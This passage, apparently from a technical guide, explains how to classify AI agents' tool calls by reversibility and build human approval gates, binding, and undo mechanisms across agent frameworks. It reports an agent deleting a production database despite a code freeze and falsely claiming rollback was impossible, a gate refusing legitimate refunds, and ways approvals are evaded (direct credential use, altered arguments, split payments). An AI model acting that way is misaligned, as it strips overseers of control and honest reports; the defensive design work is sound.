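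Many tools have no hints. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers. Trofimov and Novikov found none on 26% of 98,291 tools, but that share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the collection and filled in every hint. The destructive hint means nothing on a read-only tool, so they did not count it there, and found that only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that could inform a decision.

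Even an accurate hint often has no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source applications and developer kits handle MCP tool calls by default. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference, because the software either asked for approval anyway or ignored the hint.

Hints are still useful as a cautious default. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the call could run without enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, leaving only pairs in which the server had marked its own destructive tool as safe. Most of the benefit comes from asking when a hint is missing.

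The cautious default would cause many unnecessary prompts. For harmless tools that the researchers' software had flagged as potentially destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People may pay less attention as prompts multiply, so a developer would do better to use the cautious default for unfamiliar tools and classify the familiar ones by hand.

### Comparing the expected losses

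Some actions are neither perfectly reversible nor completely irreversible, and a reviewer may also be better at judging results than proposals. A simple calculation can weigh the two. Suppose that:

- *p* is the chance that a call is harmful, and *H* is the harm it would do.
- *b* is the share of harmful calls that a reviewer catches beforehand.
- *a* is the share that a reviewer catches afterwards.
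- *r* is the share of the harm that undoing the call removes.

The expected loss per call is then:

- Checked before: *pH*(1 − *b*) + the cost of the review
- Checked after: *pH*(1 − *ar*) + the cost of the review

If the two reviews cost the same, checking afterwards is better only when *ar* is greater than *b*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful calls before they run and 90% afterwards. Checking afterwards is better only if *r*, the share of the harm that undoing removes, is more than 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%. A file edit with a backup meets this condition if its *r* is 0.95, but a sent email doesn't, because its *r* is 0.

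If one call in 100 is harmful and each harmful call costs $1,000, the expected losses, excluding the cost of review, are as follows.

| | File edit with a backup | Sent email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Review before | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Review after | $1.45 | $10.00 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes after the email is sent does no more for that message than having no reviewer. Reviewing the file edit afterwards saves $2.55 more than reviewing it beforehand, so the later review is the better choice unless it costs over $2.55 more per call.

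A developer can also use both reviews. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, the expected loss on the file edit falls to $0.58. Adding the earlier review to the later one then lowers the expected loss by only $0.87, which probably doesn't justify interrupting someone.

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* usually falls over time as other people build on the change. It can even be negative when undoing the change makes things worse, such as when restoring a file erases a colleague's work. The formula also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for approval and any later calls that build on the mistake. Because it uses averages, it treats a small chance of ruin the same as frequent minor losses, though few businesses would consider them equivalent.

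It also leaves out wrong refusals, which can greatly reduce task performance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that scores how reversible each call is and refuses low-scoring calls. In tests with six models on simulated customer service, the gate raised the average task score for four models on airline tasks but lowered it for five on retail tasks. One model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The retail calls the gate refused most often were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers are often entitled to.

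The researchers didn't record which refused calls would have been harmful, so the number of wrong refusals is unknown. On the airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so the reversibility score may not have contributed much. The safest conclusion is that hard-to-undo calls should be checked before they run, but not automatically refused.

### Sorting the refund agent's tools

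A developer can combine the classes and the calculation into a procedure:

1. List everything a call to the tool could change, including messages and automatic jobs it could trigger, and classify the tool by its worst effect.
2. Add rules that lower the class for particular arguments, and leave every call that matches no rule in the original class.
3. Try the undo for anything in R1 or R2, including after someone else has made a change.
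4. Review R3 and R4 calls before they run and R1 calls afterwards. Do the same with R2 calls as with R1 if they fit within an agreed budget, and otherwise review them first.
5. Use the expected losses to decide close cases, and to see whether a review is worth its cost at all.

For the support agent at the online shop, the procedure might give this result.

| Call | Class | Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
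| `get_order` | R0 | None for the effect |
| `issue_refund`, as a pending entry in the shop's books | R1 | After the entry, before the shop sends the money |
| `issue_refund`, to the customer's card | R3 | Before |
| `send_email`, to a colleague | R2 | After, within a limit |
| `send_email`, to the customer | R4 | Before |

The card refund is in R3 because the shop can't take back the extra $260 without help from the customer or the payment provider. If the shop had an agreement that let it charge the card again for a fixed fee, R2 would be reasonable. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete function doesn't prove that the consequences are limited, so the shop should read the agreement before lowering the refund's class.

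A larger refund does more harm if it's wrong, but it belongs to the same class as a small one. Under R3, a supervisor would have to approve even a $5 refund. If one refund in 100 is wrong, the expected loss on a $5 refund is five cents, which is less than the cost of a minute of the supervisor's time. A shop could sensibly let small refunds through and review them each evening, as long as it also limits the daily total, since an agent may repeat a small mistake hundreds of times.

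The class of a `send_email` call depends on the recipient. A message to a colleague stays inside the company, and a correction will usually repair any mistake. The rule that lowers the class should require every address, including those copied and blind-copied, to be on a staff list. A rule that only checks for suspicious addresses would miss an unfamiliar one, and a shared address such as `team@` may forward to a contractor. Waghmare and Sufi give the same advice for databases, where a command that begins with `SELECT`, normally used to read data, can still call a function that changes something.

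A backup can also lower a call's class, but only if the software confirms before the call runs that it has saved the copy. If the save fails, the call keeps its original class.

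## Putting the review before execution

The card refund and the customer email both need a review before they run. A developer provides one by building an approval gate, and most agent frameworks now supply the main parts. The gate has to hold the call, show it to a reviewer, return the answer, and run exactly what the reviewer approved. Frameworks hold calls and return answers fairly well, but several leave the last step to the developer.

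### The life of an approval

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a code library for building agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how it handles a tool call that needs approval:

1. The SDK records an interruption, which is a note of the pending call, and doesn't execute the tool.
2. It returns the list of interruptions to the application, along with a state object that holds what it needs to continue the run.
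3. The application gets a decision on each pending call and marks the call as approved or rejected.
4. The application resumes the same run from that state.

Here is a gate for the shop's refund tool, adapted from OpenAI's example for cancelling an order. `payments.refund` and `askSupervisor` stand for the shop's own code.

```javascript
const issueRefund = tool({
  name: "issue_refund",
  description: "Refund all or part of an order.",
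  parameters: z.object({ orderId: z.number(), amount: z.number() }),
  needsApproval: true,
  async execute({ orderId, amount }) {
    return payments.refund(orderId, amount);
  },
});

const agent = new Agent({ name: "Support agent", tools: [issueRefund] });
let result = await run(agent, "The lamp in order 123 arrived broken.");

while (result.interruptions?.length) {
  const state = result.state;
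  for (const call of result.interruptions) {
    if (await askSupervisor(call)) state.approve(call);
    else state.reject(call);
  }
  result = await run(agent, state);
}
```

The line `needsApproval: true` stops the first `run` before any money moves, and the supervisor sees the order number and the $300. Otherwise, the SDK would send the money as soon as the model called the tool.

If the supervisor rejects the call, the model may propose $40 instead. The SDK holds this new call too, so the sketch uses a loop. OpenAI's own sample checks for interruptions only once, so a second request would go unanswered. The sample also prints "Approval required" and then approves the call without asking anyone. That is enough to demonstrate the mechanism, but code copied from it would approve every call without review.

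The supervisor doesn't have to answer as soon as the run pauses. The application can save the state in a database and load it when the answer arrives, perhaps the next day. OpenAI tells developers to resume from the saved state rather than start a new user turn. If the application sent "approved" as a new chat message, the model would have to propose the refund again, possibly with a different amount.

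Approvals cover the whole run, even when it involves several agents. If the support agent uses a second agent as a tool and that agent requests a refund, the request still appears in the outer run's list, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. Agent-level guardrails cover less. Input guardrails, which can run in parallel with the agent, check only the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails check only the agent that writes the final answer. A refund requested by an agent in the middle could pass both, so OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect.

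A gate also works regardless of the model's instructions. In an example from Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, the developer tells a travel assistant to book a flight without asking for confirmation, but the software still pauses because the booking function requires confirmation. It is more dangerous to write "always ask before refunding" in the instructions without adding a gate, because the framework will run the call if the model doesn't ask.

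### How frameworks differ

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes, and a developer can place a pause anywhere in a node's code. Agno's *User Confirmation* and Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* describe how a developer can require approval for particular tools. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is a sample application for a workflow engine, software that keeps long processes running through crashes and restarts.

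| Framework | What it holds | The reviewer's choices | A call nobody marked | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Calls to tools marked `needsApproval` | Approve or reject | Runs | The saved run waits |
| LangChain's LangGraph | Any code placed after an `interrupt()`, including code inside a tool | Approve, edit or reject | Runs | Waits indefinitely |
| Agno | Calls to tools marked `requires_confirmation` | Confirm, or reject with a note | Runs | Stays paused |
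| Letta | Calls to tools marked by default or for one agent | Approve, or deny with a reason | Runs | Stays paused |
| Mistral AI (beta) | Calls to functions or tools set to require confirmation | Confirm, or reject with a reason | Runs | The call stays pending |
| Temporal's sample | Actions the workflow judges risky | Approve or reject | Runs if not judged risky | Cancels the action |

Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can also require approval before a tool call runs. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Microsoft's framework can pass a decision to a person when the agent's confidence is low, and reviewers can comment on or change an action at a checkpoint. In ADK, the application responds to a held call with a confirmation that must match that call. Before choosing either, a developer should find out how it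 handles tools that aren't marked for approval and approval requests that go unanswered.

In every row of the table, an unmarked call runs, so a gate stops only the calls the developer has marked. If the shop later adds a tool called `issue_store_credit`, the agent can issue credit without review until someone marks the tool. A short piece of code can apply the cautious default here too, by marking every new tool until someone classifies it.

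Letta has a less obvious version of this problem, because marking an existing tool as needing approval affects only the agents that receive the tool afterwards. If the support agent already has `issue_refund`, the old setting applies until the developer changes it for that agent.

Marking only some tools can also separate calls that belong together. When a model calls a marked and an unmarked tool in the same reply, Agno runs the unmarked one and pauses before running the marked one, so the customer's email could go out before the refund.

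A supervisor who can edit a call can change $300 to $40 in one step, but one who can only approve or reject it has to reject it and wait for a better proposal. Letta passes the reviewer's reason back to the model and recommends making it specific. In its example, an agent tries to delete all the test records in a database, and the reviewer replies that it should delete only those older than 30 days. The agent then writes a narrower command, which Letta holds for a second approval. "Refund only the lamp, $40" should work the same way, whereas after a plain "no" the model would have to guess what to change.

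Most of these gates wait until somebody answers. This keeps the money safe, but the customer has to wait, and the facts behind the request may change in the meantime. A developer who adds a time limit should make the gate fail closed, meaning that a request nobody answers is refused. OpenAI gives this advice for agents that do cybersecurity work, and it suits refunds equally well. The timer also has to survive a restart, as Temporal's does, or a crash could leave the request pending with no deadline.

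The code around the gate can still let through a call that the reviewer didn't mean to approve. One of Agno's samples displays the prompt "Do you want to continue?" and treats the Enter key as a yes. LangGraph passes the reviewer's answer through unchecked unless the developer specifies what form it must take. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a program that only tests whether the answer is true would take the typed word "no" as approval.

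### What existing products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) also shows how common gates are. It examined 21 production agent systems as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 had approval at run time and 16 let people limit in advance which files, tools or networks an agent could reach. The paper relied on public documents, so it may have missed features that companies don't describe.

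The 15 systems differ in when they require approval. Some require it before every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks, and require approval only when a call would reach outside it. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A product with run-time approval can therefore still run most of its calls without asking the user.

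Approval prompts also differ in what they show the reviewer. By default, ChatGPT's Actions and the Manus agent asked little more than whether to allow the action. Claude Code showed the command itself or, for file edits, the lines that would change. Google's Gemini CLI explained the risk when an agent asked for wider permissions. The most common prompt was a single command with no explanation, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't.

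A refund prompt that gives only the order number and the amount has the same problem. It should also show the items in the order, their prices and the customer's message.

Many of the products offer an "always allow" button beside yes and no. It reduces interruptions but removes the review of later calls of the same kind, either for the session or permanently. If a supervisor clicks it after checking a correct $40 refund, a $300 refund the next day may go out without review. The survey found that permissions in most products could grow during a session but not shrink.

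### How a pause can issue a refund twice

One of LangGraph's two kinds of pause is fixed in advance. A developer sets it with `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after`, which stop the agent before or after a chosen node. If the node issues a refund, `interrupt_before` stops the agent before the money is sent (confirm-before-execute), and `interrupt_after` stops it afterwards (confirm-after-execute). LangChain recommends fixed pauses only for debugging. The application resumes the agent by sending an empty input, which doesn't carry a reviewer's yes or no.

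For approvals, LangChain recommends calling `interrupt()` inside a node. `interrupt()` stops the node by raising an exception. LangGraph saves the graph's state but not the line the node had reached, so when the reviewer answers, it runs the node again from the first line, repeating anything the node did before the pause. This time, `interrupt()` returns the reviewer's answer.

Suppose the shop lets refunds under $50 through without approval but checks every email to a customer. A developer might put both steps in one node:

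```python
def resolve_case(state):
    payments.refund(state["order_id"], 40)
    approved = interrupt("Send this email to the customer?")
    if approved:
        send_email(state["email"])
```

The refund then goes out twice:

1. The node starts, and the payment provider sends $40.
2. `interrupt()` stops the node, and the email waits for the supervisor.
3. An hour later, the supervisor approves the email.
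4. The node starts again, and the provider sends another $40.
5. `interrupt()` returns the approval, and the customer receives an email about a $40 refund.

The customer now has $80. Rejecting the email would have caused the same duplicate, because any answer restarts the node. If the node contained a second pause, the provider would send a third $40. The supervisor made no mistake and the gate held the email as intended, so neither would reveal the problem.

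The developer can fix this by moving the refund into its own node and giving it a key:

```python
def refund_lamp(state):
    payments.refund(state["order_id"], 40, key=state["refund_key"])

def confirm_email(state):
    if interrupt("Send this email to the customer?"):
        send_email(state["email"])
```

LangGraph saves its progress when `refund_lamp` finishes, so only `confirm_email` restarts when the supervisor answers. Putting the refund after the pause would also prevent the duplicate refund, if the shop were willing to delay it.

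The key, usually called an idempotency key, lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request and return the first result without sending more money. The key helps even with separate nodes, because a retry runs the refund again if the server crashes after the provider has sent the money but before the node finishes. LangChain warns that this can happen even when the effect comes after the approval, so both remedies are worth using.

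The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ between refunds. If the node generated a random key each time it ran, the second attempt would look like a new refund. If the key were just the order number, the provider would reject a later, legitimate refund for the table. Combining the order number with the item would work here. If the provider doesn't support keys, the node should check whether the refund already exists before sending it.

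`interrupt()` pauses LangGraph by raising an exception. Programmers often wrap risky code in a block that catches every exception. If they wrap `interrupt()` in one, the block catches that exception too, and LangGraph doesn't pause. Any refund later in the node could then run without approval.

LangGraph also matches answers to pauses by their order within the node. Suppose a node pauses for a question about a refund and then for one about an email. If the node skips the refund question when it restarts, LangGraph will apply the supervisor's answer about the refund to the email question.

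### When the approved call isn't the one that runs

A gate that pauses correctly can still run something the reviewer never approved. Binding guarantees that only what the reviewer approved will run. It fails if the arguments or circumstances change after approval, or if the agent can reach the service without going through the gate.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten agent frameworks and related tools, mostly by running small tests with a stand-in for the model. For eight approval gates, they could measure whether approved arguments stayed fixed. Three gates passed, one passed in part and four failed.

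OpenAI's SDK passed because it ties each approval to one call and its exact arguments, and won't resume if they differ. Google's kit rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the researchers sent, but someone with write access to its stored sessions could still change the arguments. LangGraph and Agno ran whatever arguments were in the saved run when it resumed. In the shop, a bug or a person with access to the saved run could change an approved $40 to $300, and the supervisor's approval would still count.

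These results describe how the gates behave by default. A team can restrict who can resume a run, and can store a copy of the approved arguments for the tool to compare with the ones it receives. New releases may also change the results, although Agno's weakness was still present in 3.1.3, the latest version Kodathala and colleagues tested.

Five of the gates, including OpenAI's, could also run an approved call twice if someone restored an older copy of the paused run and resumed it. This could happen by accident when a company recovers from a backup, so a refund needs an idempotency key even in a framework that keeps the call's arguments fixed.

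Circumstances can change while a tool call waits for approval, even if its arguments stay the same. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund at noon. At one, the customer phones the shop, and a colleague sends the $40 through the payment provider's website. At two, the supervisor approves the agent's request, and the customer receives a second $40. An idempotency key wouldn't help, because the colleague's refund didn't use it. LangChain advises developers to read the current state again after a long pause, just before making the change. Here, the tool would look up the order's refund history, find the colleague's refund and stop.

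The tool itself can also change. Suppose `issue_refund` takes amounts in cents, and the supervisor approves a refund of 4000, meaning $40. If a developer switches the tool to dollars before the run resumes, the approved number means $4,000. OpenAI's *human in the loop* suggests saving a version marker with any run that may wait for a while, so the application can resume it with matching code.

The third failure concerns credentials, the passwords or keys that authorise a program to use a service. If the support agent can also run shell commands, and the payment provider's key is stored on the same machine, the agent can contact the provider directly, bypassing the gate on `issue_refund`. It may do this without bad intentions, while looking for another way to finish the task after its first attempt fails.

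This problem was smaller before agents. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the person who approved a code change usually also held the credential that merged it. With agents, the credential may be held by the agent, separately from where the person gives approval. They note that coding agents can typically access the user's credentials from the terminal they run.

They suggest three ways to close the gap:

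- Give a separate program a short-lived credential that works only for the approved action.
- Block the agent's network access to the service, and send all requests through a program that checks for approval.
- Run the agent in a sandbox where its only option is to request the action.

For the shop, this means keeping the payment key out of the agent's environment and having `issue_refund` send a request to a separate refund service, which holds the key.

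### Four conditions before a commit

*Guarded Commits* (October 2026) combines these protections. In its design, a program called an adapter holds the only credential for an irreversible action. Each approval goes into a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter. The adapter acts only if the approval meets four conditions:

1. The workflow passed through the required approval on the route it actually took. If large refunds need a manager, an approval from the route for small refunds doesn't count.
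2. The reviewer made the decision under the version of the policy, and of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The action matches what the reviewer approved. The system checks this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. If the reviewer edited the call, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run.
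4. If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, that shortcut is valid. For a reused decision, the circumstances must match, the earlier reviewer's authority must still be good, and the system must write a new record.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the external service fails after an approval, the adapter retries with an idempotency key made from the approval record, so a service that supports such keys won't perform the action twice.

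The second condition fixes the policy and the ledger, but outside systems can still change. If a colleague sent a refund through the provider's website, it would not appear in the ledger, so the adapter would still need to look up the order before paying.

The evidence for the design comes from reconstructed past decisions, not from use in a working system. Bindschaedler and colleagues converted 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions into the form their ledger would use. Where the records included the reviewed content, the fingerprints matched every time. The part that checks for missing approvals sorted all 999 artificial test plans correctly, but the researchers had written those plans and their faults. None of the public records contained proof of the reviewer's authority, so the researchers had to invent it to test the fourth condition.

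The records provide more evidence about whether a system can safely reuse old approvals. The researchers counted how many reviews each shortcut would have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the one a person had made.

| Shortcut | Reviews skipped | Different decisions, as a share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes, reusing identical decisions | 0.9% | 0.04% |
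| Code changes, also skipping documentation edits | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations, reusing identical decisions | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Translations, also skipping "low-risk" passages | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions, reusing identical decisions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing identical decisions barely helped with code because the same change rarely comes up twice. The rule for low-risk translations did badly. Its decisions differed from the person's in about 63% of the extra reviews it skipped. The person may not always have been right, but a company shouldn't adopt such a rule without finding out why the decisions differ so often.

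A refund desk probably falls between these cases. Many requests look alike, but two customers with broken lamps still have different orders and evidence. A cautious system would reuse very few approvals, and most of the savings would have to come from a limit such as the one for small refunds.

Meeting all four conditions shows that someone with the right authority approved this action under this policy, but they may still have been wrong to approve it.

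### Showing the reviewer the exact effect

Kodathala and colleagues built a gate that also controls what the reviewer sees. A misleading prompt can win approval for the wrong action, so the reviewer shouldn't have to rely on the agent's description of its own call. Their system, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), places a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and the services it uses:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway.
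2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description of its effect, with every argument and recipient, and computes a fingerprint of it.
3. A policy allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.
4. If the policy asks, the user's phone shows a card that the gateway has written from the standard description. Any explanation from the agent is folded away and labelled as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the fingerprint and a number that identifies this approval.
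6. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the description it stored. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

The last step matters most for binding. The gateway doesn't request the arguments from the agent again, so the agent can't change them.

The user can also allow similar actions, within much tighter limits than a typical "always allow" button. The permission fixes the recipient and every other argument except some free text and the amount, which has a maximum. It also expires, works only a set number of times, and limits the total. A shop, for example, could allow several small refunds to one customer during one case.

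The researchers tested several approval designs, including ASU, in 27,108 simulated trials. The trials included four ways of misusing an approval after the user had given it, such as changing the arguments or using it twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, but none succeeded against ASU.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A confirmation written by trusted software on the agent's own computer did as well as one on the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU offered permission for similar actions. But the researchers never tested a tampered computer display, where a second device should help most. A phone also provides a signature that other people can check later. For small refunds, a trusted screen in the shop's own software is probably enough.

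The gates that bound approvals to exact actions added a moderate number of prompts. On 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email, banking and travel, they required approval 0.75 times per task on average. The average ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the type of task. At the overall average, a shop whose agent handled 200 cases a day would get about 150 requests, or two and a half hours of work if each took a minute. The agents completed all 97 tasks, but simulated reviewers answered the prompts, so the test didn't measure how many correct actions a real person would refuse.

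Both the number of prompts and the protection depend mainly on the policy. ASU can't stop an action that its policy allows without approval. When the researchers set no limit on totals, splitting a large payment into pieces small enough to avoid approval worked every time. ASU's standard policy therefore requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. With a $50 threshold, the shop's agent could send the mistaken $300 as eight refunds of $37.50, so the daily limit on small refunds matters here too.

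## Putting the review after execution

If a shop lets its agent change records during the day and a supervisor checks them in the evening, the supervisor also needs a way to correct any wrong entries. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error.

A later review needs five things to have any force:

- **A record of the effect.** The record has to show what changed in the real system, since the agent's summary may be wrong.
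- **A way back.** This is either a saved copy of the earlier state or a compensating action that somebody has tried.
- **Authority to restore.** The reviewer needs permission to run the undo, or quick access to someone who has it.
- **A deadline.** The review has to happen before the saved copy expires or other people build on the change.
- **A hold on dependent work.** The email promising $300 has to wait until someone has checked the refund.

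Much of this has to be in place before the call runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. One reason is that undoing an effect requires a reference to it, which the software has to record when the agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy permitting an action should also authorize, in advance, a later action to compensate for its effects.

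Waghmare and Sufi note that MCP's hints also leave out who may reverse a call and how long the earlier state remains available, so the developer has to find this out from the service.

A deadline also needs a rule for when the reviewer misses it. AgentEnsemble, a small agent framework, has an "after-execution gate" that stops the remaining work by default if nobody answers in time. The developer can instead make it raise an error, or continue as if a person had approved.

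### Checks on a tool's output

The quickest way to review a tool call after it runs is to check the result automatically before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes the checks a developer can attach to a tool in the OpenAI Agents SDK. An input guardrail runs before the tool and can stop the call. An output guardrail runs after the tool and can pass the result to the model, replace it with a message, or halt the run with an error.

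An output guardrail works well for a tool that only reads data. If `get_order` returns a password by mistake, the guardrail can replace the result before the model sees it.

The SDK's `rejectContent` option can mislead when a tool changes something. Used before the call, it skips the tool, but used afterwards, it only replaces the output. Suppose an output guardrail on `issue_refund` replaces the receipt for a $300 refund with the message "refund rejected". The $300 has already been sent, and the model may respond by sending another $40, leaving the customer with $340.

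The replacement message should therefore describe the real state:

```javascript
const checkReceipt = defineToolOutputGuardrail({
  name: "check_receipt",
  run: async ({ output }) => {
    if (output.amount > 50) {
      return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.rejectContent(
        "The provider has sent this refund. Do not send another.",
      );
    }
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutputFactory.allow();
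  },
});
```

The model could still ignore the message, so halting the run is safer when the amount is wrong. Halting also prevents the agent from starting the email.

These guardrails apply only to function tools that the developer defines. OpenAI's hosted tools and its built-in computer, shell and file-patching tools don't use them, so a coding agent's shell output would reach the model unchecked unless the developer added another check.

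OpenAI warns that a guardrail on the user's message can also trigger after tools have run, because the SDK runs it alongside the model by default. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the guardrail finish before the model starts.

### Reviewing a finished step

CrewAI is a framework for arranging an agent's work as a flow, in which one method starts when another finishes. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* explains how developers can add human review by marking a method with `@human_feedback`. CrewAI runs the marked method, shows its output to a person and waits for a reply before moving on.

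Whether this prevents anything depends on what the method does. In this version, the marked method only prepares a refund:

```python
@start()
@human_feedback(
    message="Send this refund?",
    emit=["approved", "rejected"],
    llm="gpt-4o-mini",
    default_outcome="rejected",
)
def propose_refund(self):
    return {"order_id": 123, "amount": 40}

@listen("approved")
def send_refund(self, result):
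    payments.refund(result.output["order_id"], result.output["amount"])
```

The supervisor sees the proposal before any money moves. If the developer called `payments.refund` inside `propose_refund`, the supervisor would see the same prompt only after the refund had been sent.

In CrewAI, the person can type any reply, and a language model converts it into one of the labels listed under `emit`. If a supervisor types "fine, but only for the lamp", the model might label the reply "approved". Fixed buttons would be safer for decisions that involve money.

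If the developer leaves out `emit`, CrewAI passes the reply to the next method and runs that method whatever the person wrote, so typing "no" doesn't stop it unless the developer's code checks for that reply. A person can also skip the review by pressing Enter, and CrewAI then uses the default outcome. CrewAI recommends choosing a safe default, but one of its samples defaults to "approved" and then publishes the content.

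A second feature, described in CrewAI's *Human Input on Execution*, applies to a whole task. When a task has `human_input=True`, the agent asks for a person's input before delivering its final answer. This suits CrewAI's example of a research report, because the report is the final answer. But in a refund case, the agent may already have called the payment tool before it asks.

A person may take hours to answer, so waiting for the answer has to use few computing resources. *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes how Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, sets the task aside in versions 3.3 and later and frees the worker that was running it until the reviewer answers. In versions 3.1 and 3.2, the task keeps running and repeatedly checks for an answer.

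### Keep, undo and checkpoints

Coding editors offer a lighter form of review. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, applies an agent's edits to the project and then lets the user keep or undo them. The edited code is already in use while the user decides. Undoing the edits restores the code but, like closing a pull request, does not reverse changes that a test has made to a database.

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in Claude Code in September 2025, it said they covered Claude's edits but not shell commands or the user's own edits, and recommended using them with version control. If Claude deleted a file with the shell command `rm`, these checkpoints wouldn't restore it.

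Version control covers more but still leaves gaps. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Git against their own system for undoing an agent's work. They scripted five failed tasks, ran each three times, undid the bad step and checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median number of file differences left | Runs that could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
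| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new, untracked files. Adding the clean command removed these, but the combination failed on the task where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Clean is also risky in everyday use because it can delete the user's own untracked files. Five scripted tasks are too few to show how often such problems occur, but each could affect an ordinary project.

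Another danger of returning an agent to an earlier point is that it may repeat actions it has already taken. Wang and colleagues note that restored agents in current frameworks can send payments again. An idempotency key built from the text of the request may not prevent this, since the model writes the request again and may word it differently.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still ran a destructive command against the application's live production database. According to the agent, the database had records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

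Lemkin learned of the deletion after it happened. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code.

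The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no gate enforced it. Lemkin got the data back because Replit had saved an earlier state and he had the authority to restore it. If he had believed the agent, he might never have tried, so a reviewer should look up the recovery options in the product itself. Separate databases offer more protection than backups, because an agent with access only to the development copy can't delete live data.

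### Building the undo into the tool

Replit's backup covered a whole project. A developer can also give each tool its own undo. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, published such a design in June 2026 for several agents that share one live system. Every tool that makes a reversible change has three parts. For a tool that drops (deletes) a database called `foo`, they work like this:

| Part | When it runs | What it does |
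| --- | --- | --- |
| `prepare` | Immediately before the action | Saves the database's structure and all its rows in a temporary folder |
| `exec` | Next | Drops the database |
| `reverse` | Only if the framework needs to undo the action | Re-creates the database from the saved copy |

The developer has to prepare for the undo before the database is dropped, because dropping it destroys the information that `reverse` requires. The undo is also available only until the agent's session commits, when CoAgent clears the temporary folder, so a supervisor who first looked the next morning would have nothing to restore from.

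The copy also misses any row that a program outside CoAgent adds after `prepare` finishes and before `exec` runs, so that row is lost. Restoring the database won't help a customer whose order failed while the database was missing.

Lyu and colleagues accept that some actions, such as sending external email or making a payment, have no `reverse`. The developer marks the tools for these actions as unrecoverable. CoAgent puts its agents in a fixed order when they start, and it refuses an unrecoverable call until every agent earlier in the order has committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed.

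This wait stops an agent from sending an email based on data that another agent is about to change, but nobody checks whether the email itself is right. If the shop's agent tried to refund $300 for the lamp, CoAgent would delay the payment and then allow it, so the shop would still need an approval gate.

For reversible actions, CoAgent relies on the agents to review the consequences of each other's work. In one test, an agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program. A second agent copied one of those services to create a trial release, but it had read the version number before the repair. Without coordination, both agents reported success and the trial release kept the faulty version. With CoAgent, the second agent received a notice when the version changed and corrected that one setting. That correction took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when a more traditional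 method made the agent start again.

When two changes take effect in the wrong order, CoAgent runs the `reverse` parts to remove the later changes and then applies everything in the right order, without asking a model.

Lyu and colleagues tested the design on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials of each. Agents without coordination reached a correct final state in 13% of trials. Compared with running the agents one after another, CoAgent finished the work 1.4 times as fast, but its correctness was about five percentage points lower. In the five trials that account for the difference in correctness, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

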